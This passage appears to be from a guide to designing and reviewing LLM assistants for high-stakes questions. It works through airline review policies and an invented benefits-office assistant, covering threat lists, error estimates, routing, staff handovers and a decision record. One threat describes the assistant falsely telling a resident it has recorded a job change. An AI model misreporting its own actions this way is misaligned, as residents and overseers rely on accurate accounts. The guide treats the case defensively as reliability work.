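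Making people more cautious in general can lead them to reject more correct answers as well as wrong ones. A 400-person trial reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues tested disclaimers, highlighting of uncertain passages, and answers that left the conclusion to the reader. All three reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people tell when to rely on the model. The confidence a system displays also has to match the quality of its answers. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) noticed that it did not always do so, and became less willing to use the AI.

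### Which outputs to review

The airline has 600 reviewer hours a month and expects C$141,120 of harm, C$128,000 of it from refund questions. The table compares four policies, assuming that a reviewer catches 40% of false answers when given three minutes and 10% when given 22 seconds. The last policy uses the confidence bands from the table of refund questions, where the 400 of every 1,000 answers below 99% confidence contained 77 of the 80 errors.

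| Policy | Answers reviewed | Hours | Harm prevented a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer | 100,000 | 600 | C$14,100 |
| Review a random 5% | 5,000 | 250 | C$2,800 |
| Review all refund answers | 10,000 | 500 | C$51,200 |
| Review refund answers below 99% confidence | 4,000 | 200 | C$49,300 |

Having a person approve every output takes the most time and prevents about a quarter as much harm as reviewing only the refund answers. If reviewers cost C$40 an hour, it costs more than it saves. It makes sense when there are few outputs and each could do serious damage, as with a hospital's discharge letters.

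When reviewers see only uncertain answers, they also encounter errors more often, which should keep them more alert. About 19% of the answers in the last row are false, compared with 2% of all answers. However, reviewers never see the model's confident errors. For the most severe cases, the airline should therefore review every answer, or have a person answer without seeing the model's draft.

The quality of the confidence score can matter more than the accuracy of the model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

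Random sampling protects few customers, but it is the only one of the four policies that can reveal confident errors across all types of question at a reasonable cost. The airline has to adjust the measured error rate for errors the reviewers miss. A sample of 5,000 answers would contain about 100 false ones, and reviewers who catch 40 would report an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%.

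The number of errors caught is a poor measure of how well review works, because it falls both when the model improves and when reviewers stop reading. Approval records can be just as ambiguous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited, which could mean that those notes were good or that nobody checked them. The airline can plant errors to test its reviewers. If it puts 50 wrong deadlines in the review queue, keeps them from reaching customers, and reviewers catch 20, the reviewers' escape rate is 60%.

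Human review is a formality if reviewers have too many answers to check, can't see the fare rule, don't know the subject, or face so much trouble for rejecting an answer that they never do it. An airline whose reviewers approve nearly every planted error should set their catch rate to zero in its risk estimate, even if each approval has a person's name on it.

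## A worked example, from first sketch to recorded decision

An invented case shows how the threat list, the estimates and the choice of design fit together. A US benefits office wants an assistant to answer residents' questions about food assistance. Every volume, error rate and cost for the office is an assumption, but the situation is realistic. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are rolling out chatbots to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Advocates told Axios there is little evidence of safeguards.

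The office sorts a sample of past calls into three types and expects 200,000 questions a month.

| Type of question | Example | Questions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Which documents do I need for my interview? | 140,000 |
| A person's own amounts and deadlines | When is my renewal form due? | 50,000 |
| Not covered by the office's documents | Does my local branch print replacement cards on the spot? | 10,000 |

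Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* lists similar questions as good uses for a chatbot, including required documents and payment dates. The office treats only wrong amounts and deadlines as severe. This is a simplification, because bad advice about an interview can also cause someone to lose their benefits.

### The sketch and four threats

The first sketch has six boxes: receive the question, ask for missing details, find the rule, find the resident's record, write the reply, and pass the question to staff. Asking for missing details may matter more than the search. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models on questions about SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. Models that gave a single reply met 28.2% of the experts' criteria on average. Web search raised this to 32.7%, and a conversation with a simulated resident, without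 search, raised it to 52.7%.

The residents' records are in a case system, a database that the assistant can read but not change. The office sets one limit: the assistant must never state a resident's own amount or deadline unless the figure comes from the case system. Working through the points where somebody acts on the model's text, the team then writes its main threats in the fixed form used earlier for the airline:

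1. When a resident asks about their own renewal, the system states that the form is due in June, although it is due in May. The resident acts on it by sending the form late, which costs a month of benefits. The resident notices when the payment does not arrive.
2. When a rule has just changed, the system states the old list of documents. The resident acts on it by bringing the wrong papers to an interview, which delays the application. The caseworker notices at the interview.
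3. When a resident asks about something the documents do not cover, the system states that the local branch prints cards on the spot. The resident acts on it by making a wasted trip. The front desk notices, but nobody tells the team.
4. When a resident mentions a new job, the system states that it has recorded the change. The resident acts on it by not reporting the job again, which leads to an overpayment that they must repay. An auditor notices months later.

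The office does not need to estimate an error rate for the last threat, because it can remove most of that threat now. Whenever a resident mentions a change in their circumstances, the software adds a fixed notice that the assistant cannot record changes, with a link to the right form.

### Three designs compared

The team compares three designs:

- Model alone: the model answers from its training and from whatever the resident writes.
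- Retrieval: the software also fetches policy pages and the resident's past letters.
- Lookup: code reads amounts and deadlines from the case system and inserts them into a template. All other questions go to retrieval with a second model checking each claim, and the assistant abstains if the check fails.

The table gives the number of wrong answers a month, with the share of all questions of that type in brackets.

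| Design | Procedure | Own amounts and deadlines (severe) | Not covered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11,200 (8%) | 10,000 (20%) | 5,000 (50%) | 26,200 |
| Retrieval | 2,800 (2%) | 4,000 (8%) | 3,000 (30%) | 9,800 |
| Lookup | 2,100 (1.5%) | 100 (0.2%) | 500 (5%) | 2,700 |

The lookup design makes a little over a quarter as many errors as retrieval, but only one fortieth as many severe ones. The rates are high for questions that the documents do not cover because models tend to answer anyway. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that chatbots tested by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, rarely replied that they did not know an answer about public services.

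The lookup design also sends 16,000 questions a month to staff: 4,000 on procedure, 3,000 on amounts and deadlines, and 9,000 that the documents do not cover. At $5 each, that costs $80,000. The other designs are assumed to send none. Compared with retrieval, the lookup design prevents 3,900 severe errors at about $21 each, even if preventing the other errors saves nothing. By Vals AI's figures, SNAP paid about $95 billion to about 37 million recipients in fiscal year 2025, or about $210 a month each. The lookup design therefore pays for itself if at least one in ten of the severe errors it prevents would have cost someone a month of benefits.

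The choice does not depend on the exact rates. If the lookup were wrong 2% of the time, ten times the assumed rate, it would make 1,000 severe errors a month, still a quarter as many as retrieval. But the estimate of the remaining harm would be much too low, so the office has to measure the rate before launch.

### Staff make mistakes too

The 2,700 wrong answers exclude mistakes by the staff who take over questions, and there could be many of those. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions got 49% right on average, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

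If the office's staff did no better, they would get 8,160 of the 16,000 questions wrong. The lookup design would then produce 10,860 wrong answers in total, more than retrieval. It would still produce far fewer severe ones, about 1,630 compared with 4,000, because only 3,000 of the questions passed to staff concern amounts and deadlines. Staff should do much better than 49%, because the experiment's questions were deliberately hard and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas staff can open the resident's record. But the office should not assume that staff will answer every question correctly.

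The office also has to decide whether staff see the assistant's draft answer. In the experiment, suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest. The assistant sends staff the questions it failed to answer reliably, so its drafts for those questions will be among its worst, and the office decides to hide these drafts.

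### The new weak point

The lookup helps only with questions that reach it. A program called a router reads each message and decides which path it takes. Misrouting means sending a question down the wrong path, for instance because a resident writes "I moved in with my sister, do I still have until the end of the month?" and the router takes this for a question about procedure. If m is the share of questions about amounts and deadlines that go to retrieval by mistake, the number of severe errors a month is

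50,000 × [(1 − m) × 0.2% + m × 8%]

With m at 3%, the 48,500 questions on the lookup path produce 97 severe errors, and the 1,500 misrouted ones produce another 120. The router causes a larger number of severe errors than the lookup whenever m is above about 2.4%. The second model's check might catch some of the 120, but messages that are hard to route are probably hard for the model too, so the office keeps the 8% severe-error rate.

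A misrouting rate of 3% may be optimistic. *Switchcraft* (2026), a router that picks which model should handle a request, misrouted 12.7% of requests in conversations of up to four turns and about 19% in those of five to 20 turns. Its error rate was 7.4% for the shortest requests and 25.7% for the longest. These figures are not forecasts for the office's router, because choosing a model is a different job from recognising a question about a deadline. But the office's follow-up questions, which improve the answers, also make conversations longer and could raise the error rate, so the router should classify the conversation again after every message.

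Published tests can't settle how well a router will work here. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) notes that real routing logs are confidential, so its tests rely mainly on public datasets and single messages. The office can test the router on its own call records.

The office can also choose which kind of error its router makes more often. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), a study of a deployed voice assistant, treats sending a request to the wrong function as high risk and labelling it "unclear" as low risk, because an unclear request only leads to one more question. This choice is easy to implement if the router produces a confidence score. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for public-service assistants at mass gatherings, compares each message with about 520 labelled examples, takes the label of the closest one and uses the similarity as the confidence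 score. When the office's router has a low score, the assistant asks, "Is this about your own case?"

The office also adds a filter after the retrieval path. If a reply states a date or sum specific to the resident ("Your form is due on 30 June"), ordinary code holds it back and sends the question to the lookup. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the 120 errors but also wrongly holds back 1% of procedure answers. Staff then handle 1,400 more questions at a cost of $7,000, or about $65 for each of the 108 severe errors prevented. About 110 severe errors a month remain.

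*Route Before Response* (2026), a paper on routing in customer service, recommends counting three kinds of mistakes separately: choosing the wrong path, answering when the system should have stopped, and refusing when it should have answered. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the 12 errors that pass the filter and the 1,400 answers it needlessly withholds.

For each threat, AWS recommends at least one control that prevents it and one that detects it. To detect wrong deadlines, the office has a program check every date and sum that residents received that day against the case system. Staff can then write to anyone who got a wrong date or sum, usually before the deadline passes.

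### Would a better model change the choice?

To match the lookup on severe errors, retrieval would have to cut its error rate on amounts and deadlines from 8% to 0.2%. If the rate halved every year, this would take more than five years.

A smaller improvement would change other parts of the design. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors in retrieval. The lookup would then prevent about 300 severe errors a month, and its 3,000 handovers to staff would still cost $15,000. That is about $50 per error prevented, which is still worth paying. The second model's check on procedure answers currently prevents 700 minor errors for $20,000 in handovers, or about $29 per error prevented. With the new model it would prevent about 70, at $286 each if it declined as many questions as before, and the office should probably drop the check.

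The new model also has to be better at this job. On Vals AI's list of October 2026, GPT-6 Sol met 56.63% of the criteria, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol met 66.51%. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token, which may partly explain its lower score. Claude Opus 5 was first with 76.93%, ahead of the newer Claude Opus 5.5 with 70.64%. The grading model's results matched those of human experts on 80.6% of a sample of criteria, so small gaps between scores may not mean much.

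### The argument against designing around today's models

Some developers think most of this work is wasted. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), a blog post about the software that surrounds a model, predicts that almost all of that software will "dissolve into the next generation of models" and that teams that treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it.

There is good evidence that findings about one model often don't hold for newer ones. In the Stanford retest of 50 published findings, Queen and Zou found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer models by September 2026 and another 34% had weakened. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a practical example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so Anthropic's developers built resets that cleared the text. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have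 this problem, so the resets became "dead weight". Leftover workarounds like these can also limit what a better model can do.

Delay also harms residents. Vals AI reports that waits on state offices' phone lines routinely exceed an hour. If the lookup takes six months longer to build than simple retrieval, residents will spend those months relying on the phone lines or asking a general chatbot, which may be worse than either design.

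Even a stronger model would need the lookup, because a resident's renewal date is only in the case system and no amount of training can provide it. General rules can be unavailable to the model too. In a sample conversation that Vals AI publishes, a resident asks how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri. According to the experts, each payment expires 274 days after the state issues it. The model found the two methods that federal rules allow but could not tell which one Missouri uses, and reported that the state's policy memos are behind a password. Vals AI concludes that the bottleneck is data, not model capability.

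A sceptic could fairly suggest letting a good model read the case system. The model would then only have to pick the right record and copy a date, which it might do correctly 99.8% of the time, so there is much less to disagree about. But once the connection to the case system exists, having code insert the date takes little extra work and is easier to test.

More capable models may also be less dependable than their scores suggest. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to mid-2026. They measured reliability by whether models behave consistently, handle rewording and predict when they are likely to fail. Reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately in a customer-service simulation and barely at all on general research tasks. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the simulation, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common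 violation for every model.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, but current models are far from perfect. While models still make mistakes, an office can route a model's failures to staff only if the model keeps failing on the same questions. Their tests do not include models released since mid-2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

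The two sides agree on more than the blog post's tone implies. Anthropic has an interest in developers relying on its models, but it still advises having a user confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and says that dedicated tools can be worthwhile when the stakes are high. Where the two sides still differ, *The Two-Speed Roadmap* (2026) suggests making any workaround easy to remove and writing down what would trigger its removal. The office can treat the lookup as permanent and the check on procedure answers as temporary. It sets the trigger for removing the check at an error rate of 0.5% for retrieval without it. At that rate, using the check would cost more than $100 for each minor error prevented.

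### The decision record

Software teams have long written short records of their design decisions. Michael Nygard's 2011 format, as arc42 summarises it, has a title, context, decision, status and consequences, including the bad ones. vulekamali's *0000 Architecture Decision Record template*, from a South African government site, adds the people who decided and the options they considered. A record for a system built on a language model also needs the error rates behind the decision, the tests that could prove those rates wrong, and the events that would require the team to reconsider the decision.

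| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Code looks up each resident's amounts and deadlines. All other questions go to retrieval with a check on each claim, and the assistant abstains if the check fails. A filter stops retrieval from giving personal dates or sums. |
| Status | Accepted on 1 December 2026, subject to the launch tests |
| Rejected: model alone | Cheapest and fastest to build, but 10,000 severe errors a month |
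| Rejected: retrieval for everything | Ready six months sooner and with no handovers, but 4,000 severe errors a month |
| Assumptions | The volumes and error rates in the tables above; misrouting of 3%; a filter that catches 90% of the resulting errors; staff who are wrong on no more than 10% of the questions they receive; only amounts and deadlines are severe |
| Bad consequences | 17,400 questions a month to staff, at $87,000; templates to maintain; stiff replies |
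| Residual risk | About 110 severe and 2,600 other wrong answers a month from the assistant, plus up to 1,740 from staff. The director of the benefits office accepts this risk. |
| Owner | The manager who runs the assistant, by name, with support from the security team |
| Temporary parts | The check on procedure answers, until retrieval alone is wrong less than 0.5% of the time |

Microsoft describes residual risk as an expected property of systems whose output varies, not as a failure of engineering. An office that writes down "about 110 severe errors" may find the estimate uncomfortable but can compare it with the number that actually occur.

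The launch tests turn the main assumptions into limits that the system can fail:

| What the office tests | Passes if |
|---|---|
| 1,500 lookups with known answers | None is wrong, which supports a rate below 0.2% |
| 2,000 real questions about amounts and deadlines, including long conversations | No more than 45 go to retrieval, which supports a rate below 3% |
| 300 retrieval replies with a planted personal date or sum | The filter holds back at least 281 |
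| 1,000 procedure questions | No more than 15 answers are wrong |
| 400 questions that the documents do not cover | No more than 20 get a false answer |
| 300 messages that mention a change in circumstances | No reply claims to have recorded it |
| 200 questions that the assistant has passed to staff | Staff get no more than 20 wrong |

The limits for severe errors allow for chance at 95% confidence. The limits for procedure questions, uncovered questions and staff do not, because a somewhat higher rate there would not change the decision. Passing every test on old questions is not enough. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a randomised trial that AI in legal settings needs rigorous testing in the context where people will use it, so the office starts with one branch for a month.

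Several events reopen the record:

| Event | What the office does again |
|---|---|
| A new model, whether the office chose it or the developer retired the old one | All launch tests, and the decision on temporary parts |
| A new data source, such as pages from local branches | The tests on procedure and uncovered questions, after naming someone who keeps the pages up to date |
| A new power to act, such as recording a change of income | The threat list, from the first sketch |
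| A monthly sample in which a rate exceeds its limit | The comparison of designs, with the measured rate |

Letting the assistant take a new kind of action requires the most work, because it changes the threats. If the assistant can only read records but says it has recorded a new job, the reply is false but the record doesn't change. Once it can write to records, it may enter the wrong income, and a program may then cut the resident's payment without anyone reading the reply.

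Assumptions also go out of date at different speeds. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) observes that one new release can change a ranking of models, while a finding about trust or workflow may stay useful much longer. The office puts a date on every rate and expects to replace the model's error rates first. Its estimate of how often staff make mistakes will probably last until it changes their training or the rules.

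### Signs of a weak record

A reviewer who knows little about language models can still find most weak records. The quickest check is to look for a number that could turn out to be wrong. "Residual risk: low" contains no such number, and neither does a launch test that ends with "results are satisfactory". The reviewer can also check what the rejected options did better. In the office's record, the rejected retrieval option would have been ready six months sooner. If every rejected option is worse in every respect, the team probably wrote the record after making up its mind, and a contract signed before the record's date would confirm it.

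Rates taken from publications, rather than measured on the office's own questions, are probably old. Gabashvili found that 69% of the evaluations published in 2026 tested models that had been out for at least a year. Rates that are unchanged after the launch tests suggest that nobody entered the results.

Some faults are easier to see by following one question through the design. The reviewer can pick the message about moving in with a sister and ask which path it takes, who would notice if the router got it wrong, and what the resident would lose. The total is too low if the record gives an error rate for the lookup but none for the router, or if it leaves out questions passed to staff.

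Finally, the reviewer checks the owner and review schedule at the end of the record. If the owner is "the project board" or "the vendor", usually nobody will rerun the tests. With "review annually", a model could change in February without anyone checking until December. The reviewer can ask which model is running today and compare its name with the one in the launch tests.
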